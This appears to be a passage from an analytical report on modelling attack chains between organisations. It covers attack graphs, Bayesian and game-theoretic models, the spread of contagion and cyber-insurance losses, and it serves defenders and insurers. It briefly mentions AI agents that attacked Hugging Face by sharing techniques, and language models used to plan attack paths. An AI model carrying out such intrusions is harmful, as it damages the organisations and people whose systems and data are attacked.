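If an attacker runs a downloadable model on their own computers, the AI company can't see any of the attack. Investigators must then reconstruct the campaign from victims' logs or find the attacker's server. Gambit found the server behind the September 2026 card theft, but only after the attacker had got into at least 27 companies.

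## Modelling a chain with attack graphs and Bayesian networks

An attack graph is a diagram of the steps open to an attacker and the conditions each one needs. Defenders can use it to look for routes that nobody has used yet, whereas matching alerts can reveal an attack that has already begun. If analysts can put a probability on each step, they can also estimate how likely an attack is to succeed and revise the estimate when one organisation discovers a break-in.

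### Building the graph

Analysts often start from the attacker's goal and work backwards. In the insurance case, the graph might take four stages to draw:

1. The goal is a copy of the customer records. The attacker needs a foothold in the insurer's network from which the records are reachable.
2. A foothold can come from a malicious update to the claims program or from a remote session in the IT provider's name.
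3. The update works only if the attacker controls the supplier's releases and the insurer installs them automatically. The remote session works only if the attacker has a technician's credential and the insurer accepts connections from the provider.
4. Access at either firm can come from a direct attack on it or from control of the login service that both firms rent.

An action such as the malicious update is an "all" point, meaning it needs all of its conditions, so defenders can block it by removing any one of them. Having a foothold is a condition, which is an "any" point. Attackers can meet it in any of several ways, so defenders have to block every one. If the insurer stopped installing updates automatically, it would close the supplier route but leave the provider route open. Moving the records out of reach of both footholds would close both routes.

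### From a network scan to a graph

Drawing an attack graph by hand is practical for four companies with a few links between them, but a network of thousands of machines needs software. MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) is a widely used program designed to work with ordinary security scans. Its inputs are each machine's software and known flaws, the connections the network allows, the users' accounts, and a policy on who may access which data.

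MulVAL also has a few hundred lines of general rules about what attackers can do. Under one rule, if a program has a flaw that lets outsiders run commands, and an attacker can connect to that program, the attacker can run commands with the program's permissions. The software applies the rules to the known facts, adds each conclusion as a new fact, and continues until nothing new follows. It then compares the data an attacker could reach with the policy and reports every violation, with the steps that lead to it.

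On a real network with about 700 users, MulVAL's scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one gave an outsider a way in. The administrators fixed that one and could leave the other three, because fixing them would have required restarting machines that people were using. MulVAL can also add hypothetical flaws to test what would happen if someone discovered a new one. For a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, MulVAL took 12 seconds to test every possible single flaw and 273 seconds to test every pair.

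The first version listed attack paths one by one, and the number of paths could grow exponentially. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) solved this in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* by recording each use of a rule and joining the records into a single graph. Each use of a rule becomes an "all" point, which requires all its conditions to hold, and each conclusion becomes an "any" point, which can be reached through any one of the rule uses leading to it. The branches end at the facts from the scan. The size of the graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. In an older method, each point described the state of the whole network, which has more than a quadrillion possible states with 50 yes-or-no facts. That method had produced 10 million connections for ten machines with five flaws each.

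This saving depends on an assumption that *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) made explicit: the attacker never needs to backtrack, because gaining one kind of access never takes away another. The software can then ignore the order of the steps. But defenders do take access away, as Salesloft and Salesforce did in August 2025 when they cancelled Drift's tokens and closed every route that used them. A logical attack graph therefore shows the most access an attacker could accumulate if nobody responded.

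MulVAL's original rules also could not represent a supplier whose product turns malicious. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) added rules for the systems that build software and the keys that sign it. Under these rules, if an attacker controls a build system, the programs it produces are malicious. Any computer that runs one of those programs comes under the attacker's control, and if that computer also builds software, the process repeats.

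The main example is the 2023 attack on 3CX, which makes business phone software. Attackers had altered another company's trading program, and a 3CX employee installed it on a personal computer. The attackers used the employee's VPN connection to enter 3CX and then also altered its product, which affected its customers. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which came through a compromised security scanner, has the same structure. The new rules can model such a chain at any length, but they require facts about every company's build systems, and customers rarely have those facts.

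### Adding probabilities

A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables, each with a probability that depends on the variables leading to it. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, by Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, combines Bayesian networks with attack graphs. Each variable in the combined graph records whether the attacker has gained a particular kind of access. The model calculates the probability that the attacker gains each kind of access from the graph, the probability that each step succeeds, and the probability that somebody attacks. Administrators can use the results to choose defences within a budget.

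At an "all" point, the product rule applies:

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If any condition is missing, the probability is zero. At an "any" point, the attacker fails only if every available way fails:

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This formula counts only the ways whose conditions hold.

In a small example from the paper, an attacker can take control of a file server through either of two flaws. The chance that somebody attacks is 0.7. The first flaw works with probability 0.85 and then leads to full control with probability 0.65. The second works with probability 0.70 and then always leads to full control. The chance that an attacker gains control is:

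0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.85 × 0.65) × (1 − 0.70 × 1.00)] ≈ 0.606

Suppose the administrator then discovers that an attacker controls the server. Before the discovery, the probability that an attacker had exploited the second flaw was 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49. Exploiting that flaw always gives control, so Bayes' rule raises this probability to 1.00 × 0.49 ÷ 0.606, or about 0.81. The discovery also raises the probability of every later step that control of the server makes possible.

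However, their way of updating can give wrong answers because it treats the two flaws as independent, although both depend on whether anybody attacks. This does not affect the figure of 0.81, but the same calculation for the first flaw would also give about 0.81, when the exact answer is 0.88. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, point out that the method is valid only for chains in which each step leads to just one next step. The method is therefore not valid where two suppliers depend on the same login service.

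The two papers also differ on the graph's starting probability, which is the chance of an attack. If it is 0.7, evidence of one break-in raises the probability of every other, even on unrelated routes, because it confirms that there is an attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues find this misleading and set the starting probability to 1. This suits the risk formula better because the result is then the probability that an attempt succeeds, and analysts can estimate the frequency of attempts separately.

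Updating the probabilities exactly is slow if done naively. A table of every combination of 40 yes-or-no variables would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this with the junction tree algorithm, which groups the variables into small overlapping clusters and passes summaries between them. It can handle graphs with hundreds of points, and if the network consists of loosely connected groups of machines, update time grows only in proportion to the graph's size. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Lupu, 2016) reports an approximate method that works on graphs with thousands of points. Both papers report tests on artificial graphs, which assess the methods' speed and arithmetic but don't show whether the probabilities would match real attacks.

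### The insurance case in numbers

Suppose an attacker has a 0.10 chance of getting into the software supplier and a 0.10 chance of getting into the IT provider. From the supplier, the attacker completes the remaining two steps with probability 0.5, and from the provider with probability 0.4. The supplier route then succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the provider route with probability 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the two routes are independent, the chance that the attacker gets the records is:

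1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.088

Now suppose that the only way into either firm is a failure of the login service they share, which has a 0.10 chance of happening and lets the attacker into both. The chance of getting the records is then:

0.10 × [1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4)] = 0.07

The table also includes a case in between, where the login service fails with probability 0.05 and separate attacks on the two firms are just likely enough to keep each firm's total probability at 0.10.

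| Probability that the attacker… | Independent break-ins | Partly shared cause | Fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets the records | 8.8% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| gets into both firms | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| is in the provider, if in the supplier | 10% | 53% | 100% |
| gets the records, if in the supplier | 52% | 61% | 70% |

The shared service slightly lowers the insurer's risk, because the attacker gets into both firms on the same occasions instead of having two separate chances. But it raises the chance of a break-in at both firms from 1% with independent break-ins to 10% with a fully shared cause. This is bad for anyone who depends on both, and it weakens any protection that relies on at least one of them staying secure. For example, if the insurer asked the provider to approve every update from the supplier, an attacker would need to control both firms to get a malicious update through.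 The comparison assumes that sharing does not change the risk at each firm. A specialist login service might be more secure than anything the two firms could run themselves, which would lower all the figures.

The shared cause matters even more after a theft. Suppose the insurer discovers that somebody has copied the records. If break-ins are independent, the probability that the attacker got in rises from 10% to 59% for the supplier and from 10% to 49% for the provider. If investigators then confirm a break-in at the supplier, the probability for the provider falls to 13%, because the supplier's break-in is enough to explain the theft. With a fully shared cause, it would be 100%. An insurer that did not know about the login service might therefore stop investigating the provider when it should be cancelling the provider's credentials.

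### Where the step probabilities come from

The traditional source of probabilities for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how serious published flaws are. Poolsappasit and colleagues calculate a probability by multiplying three of its ratings (where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is and how many times the attacker must log in) and doubling the result. Under the version of CVSS they used, this gives values between about 0.12 and 1.00, so even a flaw that hardly anybody could exploit gets a probability of about 12%. The ratings were not designed as probabilities. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge this but note that researchers often use them for lack of anything better.

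The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes closer to a real probability. It uses data on observed attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will try to exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. This helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but an attack graph needs the chance that an attempt will succeed against a particular organisation. EPSS covers attempts against any organisation, whether or not they succeed.

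Neither system covers the steps that matter most in a chain between organisations. The attackers in the Drift case signed in with genuine tokens, and LiteLLM's users installed a malicious release from its usual source. A working credential has no score because it is not a software flaw, so analysts have to ask experts how likely such steps are. Touzet and colleagues recommend asking in a structured way, checking experts' calibration (whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) and reporting the uncertainty in their answers. This makes the estimates easier to check, but experts have few documented cases to learn from, and their agreement is weak evidence if they have all read the same incident reports.

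A step's probability of success also depends on the attacker. Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, ran automated attack tools for 1,700 hours on a simulated network. On average, one tool compromised 97% of the machines, another compromised 7%, and a third found 23% but compromised none. As the Zero Energy results showed, success rates can also change completely from one model to the next, so a probability measured with today's tools may soon be far too low.

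Errors in the step probabilities multiply along a chain. If each of three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two, the probability for the whole route could be wrong by a factor of eight. The model is therefore better for comparing two defences than for predicting how often attacks will succeed, since many of the errors affect both sides of the comparison.

### A test against human attackers

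*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what skilled attackers achieved on the networks of eight fictitious organisations, which had 199 machines in total. Nexpose, a commercial scanner, supplied MulVAL with the list of flaws. Two teams, one from Sweden's defence research agency and one from its armed forces, then attacked the networks for 48 hours using only publicly available tools.

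| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Machines | Taken over by the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine if MulVAL had classified a takeover as impossible. The 34 "impossible" machines they took over are much stronger evidence against the program than the 74 "possible" machines they didn't. Those 74 are weak evidence because the teams might have taken them over with more time.

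For all 34 machines, the scanner had missed the flaws that the teams used. When Sommestad and Sandström added those flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more machines. For the other 27, it predicted that attackers could get in but not that they could take full control, because it treated attacks from outside as giving only an ordinary user's permissions. With both problems corrected, it predicted all 40 successful attacks. But if any level of access counted as a predicted takeover, MulVAL also listed most of the machines that the teams never took over.

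The networks were more out of date than a typical company's, and Sommestad and Sandström urge caution in interpreting a single test. Still, well-known flaws should have made prediction easier. The test also provides little evidence about attacks through suppliers, because MulVAL was used to find ways in from the internet, not trust between companies. The results suggest that an attack graph with sound logic can still make poor predictions if the scan is incomplete or a rule is wrong about what a flaw gives an attacker.

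### Nobody holds the full map

A company can scan its own network but not its supplier's. The insurer may know that its provider uses remote access without knowing who else has the provider's credentials or which login service its staff use. The provider has good reason not to publish these details, since a complete attack graph would help an attacker plan.

The junction tree algorithm suggests a way round this, because its clusters exchange only probabilities for the variables they share. In principle, the supplier could keep its internal graph private and give the insurer only the chance that an attacker gains control of its updates. The provider could do the same. But if the insurer received a figure of 10% from each firm and knew nothing about the login service, it would assume the risks were independent and put the chance of a break-in at both at 1%. So each firm would also have to disclose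 which outside services it depends on.

Manufacturers face a similar problem with physical supply chains. *Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions* (2026) proposes a method in which firms share compressed summaries of their operations instead of raw data on stock and orders. Together the summaries can reveal a disruption at a common supplier, even though no firm or central coordinator has a full map of the supply chain. Only the two firms on either side of the disrupted link learn where it is, and the others get a general warning. Attackers would be harder to trace this way than a shortage of silicon, because they try to look normal. But limiting who learns the location could suit companies that want warnings without revealing their suppliers.

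Even with a complete map, an attack graph can contain too many paths for anyone to read. MulVAL found 495,360 attack paths in the 199 machines of the Swedish test. Combining several companies' graphs would produce more, but companies usually connect through only a few accounts and services. Analysts could therefore model each company in detail and represent the others by those links. Large shared services would make this harder because they connect many companies at once.

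Another remedy is to have AI build graphs from public information. *MM-AttacKG* (2025) uses language models to turn threat reports, including their images, into graphs of what attackers did. This could reconstruct a chain across companies from the accounts each of them publishes, but only after the attack, and the graph would include only the steps those accounts describe.

Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GARAGE*, tried to predict attacks instead. They studied cars, where a serious attack often crosses several components but assessments tend to examine one at a time. They gave language models a database built from 12,786 published flaws and 140 incident reports, and asked for attack paths against four cars that researchers had already broken into. To keep the models from recalling the answers, they removed each known attack from the database and the car's name from the question. The models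 could produce the general plan of an attack, but the technical details still needed an expert. The tests used older models, such as GPT-5.2, so newer ones may need less help.

In 2026, a second paper titled *Cybersecurity AI* compared attack graphs produced by several language models and by human experts in five exercises. In one exercise, the best model's graph included the attacker's trial and error, while another model's graph missed the key flaw. A plausible graph can therefore lack a crucial step, and a defender without a complete map would struggle to notice the gap.

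### Attackers who change plan

A Bayesian attack graph usually has fixed probabilities. Muñoz-González and colleagues, like other researchers, assume that exploiting a flaw on one machine does not make it easier to exploit the same flaw on another, that attackers do not improve during the attack, and that all attackers have the same skills. They also leave out unpublished flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face violated most of these assumptions within days by copying techniques that had worked for other agents and finding new flaws in Artifactory.

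They also moved back and forth between organisations. A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so analysts remove any path that leads back to access the attacker already has. Those paths don't matter if the attacker never loses access, but they may matter if one company shuts the attacker out and the attacker returns through another.

A Markov decision process is a better model of an attacker who reconsiders after each step. It lists the situations the attacker can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. The attacker's best chance of success from a situation s is:

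V(s) = the highest value, over all available actions, of Σ P(next situation) × V(next situation)

The value is 1 once the attacker reaches the goal and 0 once defenders have shut the attacker out. Software works backwards from these two values to find the best action in every other situation.

Suppose the attacker targeting the insurer tries one route and, if that fails, tries the other. Break-ins are independent and have the same probabilities as before. A detector at either firm catches every failed attempt on that firm's route, and the firm's warning then shuts the attacker out of both routes. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting the records.

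| Detectors | Supplier first | Provider first | Attacker who knows where they are | Attacker who picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 6.9% if one is later added at the supplier |
| Supplier only | 5.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| Provider only | 8.8% | 4.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Both | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Without detectors, the order makes no difference, so an attacker who picks at random also has an 8.8% chance. The 6.9% in the first row applies only once the supplier has a detector.

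A single detector does not lower an attacker's chance of success if the attacker knows where it is, because the attacker will try the guarded route last, with nothing more to lose by getting caught. Detectors at both firms cut this attacker's chance of success to 5%. Keeping a detector's location secret also helps, because an attacker who has to guess will sometimes try the guarded route first.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies the same problem on larger graphs. The defender chooses where to put a limited number of detectors and returns at random intervals. Between visits, the attacker takes a random number of steps and chooses a direction at each point. The attacker tries to maximise the chance of reaching the target before the defender returns, and the defender tries to minimise it. In an earlier version of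 the game, the attacker had to commit to one path at the start.

They solve the game for an attacker who knows where the detectors are, one who knows only where they are likely to be, and one who knows nothing about their locations. On attack graphs of a test network and two industrial robot systems, the placements they calculated did significantly better than simple rules of thumb. The model can also limit the defender to certain points, which would suit an insurer that can put detectors only in its own network.

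Some models also include the defender's uncertainty. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), which covers industrial control systems, the defender cannot see how far the attacker has got and has to infer it from network measurements. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), both sides have incomplete information. The links in its network can represent trust as well as physical connections.

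All three models have a single defender, whereas a chain across organisations has several with different interests. In the insurance case, the supplier would pay for its own detector, but much of the benefit would go to the insurer. The supplier might reasonably decide not to buy one, which would make the provider's detector useless against an informed attacker. A contract that required both firms to install detectors, or an insurer that paid for them, could change the outcome more than a better calculation of where to put them.

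## Modelling spread and losses across many organisations

An attack graph can show how likely an attacker is to reach one target. Insurers, regulators and suppliers with thousands of customers also need to know how many organisations an attack could hit and what it would cost in total. Both answers depend heavily on whether the victims fail separately or together.

### Why dependence matters

Suppose that each of 1,000 organisations has a 1% chance of a break-in this year, so the expected number of victims is 10. If the break-ins are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) is about 3, and more than 20 victims would occur less than once in 500 years. Now suppose instead that a single event, with a 1% chance of happening each year, would hit all 1,000. The expected number is still 10, but the actual number is zero in 99 years out of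 100 and 1,000 in the other, and the standard deviation is about 100.

Most real cases fall in between. If N organisations each have a chance p of a break-in, and every pair has the same correlation ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), then:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The table uses the same 1% chance.

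| Dependence between break-ins | Standard deviation, 1,000 organisations (average 10) | Standard deviation, 100,000 organisations (average 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 31 |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 10.4 | 995 |
| All fail together | 99.5 | 9,950 |

Insurers normally make their losses more predictable by covering more customers. If break-ins are independent, adding customers cuts the standard deviation of losses from 31% of the average to 3%. With a correlation of only 0.01 between break-ins at different companies, the standard deviation stays at about 100% of the average however many customers the insurer adds. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by comparing two companies' records.

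*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) divides cyber risks into three types. Idiosyncratic risks affect one organisation, systematic risks come from a shared cause, and systemic risks involve feedback between organisations. The flaws in PaperCut were a systematic risk for the organisations that used it.

### Shared causes

A simple common-cause model gives each organisation its own chance of a break-in, p. It then adds a shared event with probability q, such as the compromise of a supplier, which leads to a break-in at each dependent organisation with probability h:

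P(break-in) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q × h)

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 companies use the same supplier. Attackers have a 1% chance of compromising the supplier each year, and if they succeed, they break into 10% of its customers. This adds an average of 0.6 victims a year, but 60 in a year when the supplier is compromised.

Analysts need to know who depends on which supplier, how often attackers compromise such suppliers, and what share of customers they then enter (h). The SolarWinds attackers entered only about 0.6% of the customers that received the altered software. Nobody has published the number of customers entered in the 2026 attacks through ConnectWise and LiteLLM, so analysts can't calculate h for those attacks.

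A Cox process applies the same idea to attacks over time by letting the attack rate itself vary at random:

variance of the number of attacks = average rate + variance of the rate

Suppose the rate is 5 attacks a year in nine years out of ten and 55 in the tenth. The average is 10, the same as with a constant rate of 10, but the standard deviation of the yearly count is about 15 instead of 3. To estimate the standard deviation, analysts need a record long enough to include some of the bad years.

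### Spread from victim to victim

A branching model follows an attack from each victim to the next ones. Its main quantity is R, the average number of new victims that each victim leads to. If R is below 1, the attack eventually dies out, and the expected total, including the first victim, is:

expected victims = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives two victims on average, 0.9 gives ten and 0.99 gives a hundred. If R is above 1, the expected number of new victims grows with every round until the attacker starts to run out of new targets.

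Suppose that each break-in yields credentials for 20 other organisations, and that each credential leads to a break-in 4% of the time. R, the average number of further break-ins that each one directly causes, is then 0.8, and an attack reaches five victims on average, including the first. If the success rate rises to 6%, R becomes 1.2 and the attack can keep growing, although about two attacks in three would still die out by chance. Small improvements in attackers' skill or in defence can therefore greatly change the number of victims when R is close to 1. To estimate R, analysts need to know how many onward connections each victim has and how often attackers manage to use them.

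Epidemic models add recovery and a limited supply of targets. The best known, the SIR model, divides organisations into those that are susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed, meaning recovered or secured. If S and I are shares of all organisations, then each day:

change in S = −β × S × I

change in I = β × S × I − γ × I

change in removed = γ × I

Here β is the number of organisations that one infected organisation would infect per day if all the others were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected organisations that recover per day. At the start of an outbreak, R is β ÷ γ, so halving the repair time halves R. If R is 1.2, a large outbreak eventually reaches about 31% of organisations, and if R is 2, about 80%. Fitting the model requires daily counts of new infections, an estimate of how many organisations are vulnerable, and recovery times.

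*A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) divides companies into subunits, such as subsidiaries, and fits the model to reported victims of LockBit ransomware between May and July 2024. The paper estimates the infection rate β at 0.547 and the recovery rate γ at 0.678. If every company had one subunit, the reproduction number R would be about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. But once one subunit was infected, each of the others in the same company had a 59% chance of catching the infection too. With the estimated mix of company sizes, R rises to about 1.4. In the simulations, 21% of companies with one subunit caught the infection within 100 days, compared with 94% of those with twelve.

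The simulated outbreak peaked on day 38, as the real one did, with 317 infected subunits compared with an estimated 273. This match is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks, because ransomware groups can also attack companies one by one, and victim counts then rise and fall with the groups' workload. The researchers also had to infer company sizes, which the data didn't include, and they chose the total number of vulnerable companies (14,210) to make the model fit.

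### Telling contagion from a shared cause

A Hawkes process is a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form, analysts need only the dates of attacks:

rate at time t = λ₀ + Σ m × e^(−δ × (t − Tᵢ))

The background rate is λ₀, and the sum runs over all earlier attacks, at times Tᵢ. Each one raises the attack rate by m, and this increase decays at rate δ. On average, an attack directly triggers m ÷ δ others, which corresponds to R in a branching model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) uses a Hawkes process to calculate how much to spend on security.

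In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) fitted a Hawkes process, in which each attack can trigger others, to the 2,528 attacks that the public database Hackmageddon listed for 2021. Each attack appeared to trigger an average of 0.61 others, with half of the effect gone within about 11 hours. When they also let the publication of software flaws raise the attack rate, the average fell to 0.56 using 175 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, and to 0.36 using nearly 18,000 flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database. Much of the apparent contagion could therefore have been many attackers responding to the same published flaws.

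A model that ignores outside events can overestimate how many further attacks each attack triggers. The estimate can even rise above 1, the threshold past which attacks could multiply without limit. In a simulation where each attack triggered an average of 0.71 others, such a model estimated 1.04.

The estimate of 0.36 could be too high, since other shared causes, such as a new criminal tool, also produce clusters. It could also be too low, because the database added about 49 flaws a day and the model may have wrongly attributed ordinary fluctuations, such as those of the working week, to them. Defenders need to distinguish shared flaws from contagion because they would patch a shared flaw but respond to contagion by cancelling credentials and cutting connections.

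### How insurers add up the losses

Insurers use the word accumulation for many claims arising from one event. To estimate it, they usually start with a scenario, such as a three-day failure of a large cloud service. They identify the customers who depend on that service, estimate each one's loss, and apply the terms of each policy:

insurer's loss = Σ min(limit, max(0, customer's loss − deductible))

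The deductible is the part of the loss that the customer bears, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Insurers can simulate thousands of possible years to estimate the probability that their total losses will exceed a given amount. They need to know who their customers and those customers' suppliers are, and they need a probability for each scenario.

Hillairet and colleagues simulated losses for 621 companies in the Paris region with combined revenue of about €39 million a day. If an outbreak happened, the median loss over 100 days was about €51 million, and the chance of losing more than €55 million was about 6%. This narrow range depends on several assumptions. An infected subunit lost 83% of its revenue on average, but for only about a day and a half in a company with one subunit. Ransomware can keep a company offline for weeks, which would make the loss many times larger. They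 also assumed a 10% chance of at least one outbreak in any 100 days, and the insurer's expected loss is proportional to the assumed outbreak frequency.

Scenarios can also cover whole economies. *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) describes a hypothetical attack on a major payments system. Losses over five years would include $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. These figures help governments and insurers plan, but they are not forecasts, and Lloyd's acknowledges that cost and frequency are difficult to model with so few precedents.

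Competition among insurers may be making accumulation worse. According to S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, it is leading some of them to cover losses that policyholders suffer when an attack hits their suppliers. One compromised supplier could then produce claims from hundreds of policyholders whose own networks the attacker never entered.

### What past incidents cost

The Cyentia Institute, a research company, collects data on incidents in which a failure at one company harms others. Its *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* covers more than 1,500 of these incidents between 2008 and 2024, which affected over 12,000 downstream companies.

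| Loss per company | Incident at one company only | Company where a multi-party incident began | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $469,100 | $4.7 million | 10 |
| 95th percentile | $26.5 million | $371 million | 14 |

Losses at downstream companies have risen over time and now roughly match those at the company where the incident began, so the total cost of an incident can be much higher than the table shows.

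The ratio of ten doesn't mean that spreading to other companies makes an attack ten times as expensive, because companies with revenue above $10 billion are about twice as likely as others to be involved in these incidents and have more to lose in any attack. Expensive incidents are also more likely to become public. The ratio was 13 in *2019 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2019) and 7 in *Ripples Across the ATT&CK Surface*. The data include accidental disclosures and attacks that only take a service offline, so they don't measure the cost of chained attacks specifically.

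Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest multi-party incidents. The median incident cost $90 million and affected 31 other organisations, and the largest affected 800. Attacks on credentials played a part in 25 of the incidents, and those 25 accounted for 68% of the losses. Compromises of the software supply chain caused $7.4 billion in losses, more than any other way of spreading. The sample shows how bad an attack can get, but because the researchers chose the incidents for their size, it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary supplier breach becomes a disaster.

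An attack can also cost companies money without reaching their computers. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, studied the customers of companies hit by the NotPetya malware in 2017. The disruption spread to these customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Many companies coped by using their own cash and bank credit, but the attack led to lasting changes in who bought from whom.

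Gofman (2020), who discussed an early version of the study, distinguished three ways such a shock can spread: lost sales and supplies, less credit between trading partners, and infection through connected computers. Attack graphs cover only the last of these, and a count of the networks that NotPetya entered would likewise leave out much of the harm. Adding up every customer's lost profit, however, could overstate the loss to the economy, because competitors may have gained some of the sales.

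Losses can spread much faster through payments between banks than through deliveries of goods. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, modelled an attack that leaves one of the five most active banks in the US wholesale payments network able to receive payments but not send them. The bank then absorbs money that other banks were counting on. The researchers estimated that this would impair 31% of the network on average, and more on some days. If other banks responded by holding on to their cash, the missed payments could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP.

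That comparison shows the scale of the disruption but does not estimate lost output, because banks send each other far more money than the economy produces and could make many of the payments later. The researchers call the study a "pre-mortem" because it assumes that the attack succeeds, so it does not estimate how likely success is. An earlier version, *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), put the affected share at 38%.

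Even this detailed model may miss some dependence between cyber incidents and financial conditions. In *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025), the same researchers note that studies tend to treat the two as independent. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage could wait for a financial crisis, when banks are already short of cash.

Few other researchers could do such a study because the necessary records are rarely public, as Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System* points out.

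### When a few events hold most of the loss

Cyber losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but make up much of the total. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, puts the median annual loss from a security breach at nearly $3 million, but the average in the top tenth of loss events at more than $28 million. In Cyentia's study of 50 large incidents, state-affiliated groups were responsible for one in five incidents but 58% of the losses.

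A common model of heavy tails is the Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (minimum loss ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail, which raises the average loss much more than the median. Suppose the minimum loss is $100,000. With an α of 1.5, the median loss is about $159,000 and the average is $300,000. With an α of 1.1, the median is only slightly higher, at $188,000, but the average is $1.1 million, and the top 1% of incidents account for about two thirds of total losses. If α is 1 or lower, the average is infinite, so in practice it depends on the largest possible loss.

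Cyentia's figures show the gap between typical and average losses. If losses in both groups in the table follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve, the average loss would be about $9.5 million for an incident at one company and $160 million for a company where a multi-party incident began. The second average would be 17 times the first, while the second median is 10 times the first. These averages depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, where there is the least data.

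Short loss records are especially misleading. Suppose attacks cost an industry $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so the true average is about $110 million a year. A ten-year record has about a 90% chance of missing the disaster and giving an average of $10 million. If it includes one disaster, the average is about $1 billion. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of nine or more. Collecting more small claims from the same ten years wouldn't improve the estimate, but a scenario model might.

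### Estimates that take AI into account

CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives rare numerical estimates of how far a sudden change in threats could push insurers' losses above plan. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimates a 25% chance that the loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) will rise at least 10 percentage points above plan in a year, a 10% chance that it will rise at least 20 points, and a chance in the low single digits that it will rise at least 30.

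These figures cover changes from any cause, and CyberCube took them from its existing model instead of calculating the effect of AI. There is a precedent in 2019, when the loss ratio of American cyber insurers rose by 30 points as ransomware spread. That is consistent with the estimate, because a rise with a 3% chance each year would occur at least once in about a quarter of all decades. But if AI is changing how often attacks happen, a model based on past volatility could underestimate the risk. CyberCube's catastrophe model has a separate "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks become easier, and the company suggests that such a period may have begun.

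*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates attackers' costs but not victims' losses. In July 2026, it put the cost of a full attack chain at $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. Cheaper attacks could mean more attempts, but the effect on losses also depends on how many organisations share the same weakness. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that companies may do too little to find flaws in shared code, because whoever finds one pays for the search while every other user benefits.

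Falling cyber insurance prices are poor evidence that the risk is low. In October 2026, Sellers (2026) reported in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper despite warnings from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan. According to S&P Global, prices have continued to fall even as losses become more frequent. Insurers can also go on cutting prices for years if the event that would make them stop is rare.

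### How far substitutes and repair limit the spread

Spread models can overestimate losses if they ignore how victims respond. A company whose supplier goes offline can buy elsewhere, use its stock or borrow until deliveries resume. Suppliers can also shut off a compromised service, as ConnectWise did, or remove a malicious release, as happened with LiteLLM.

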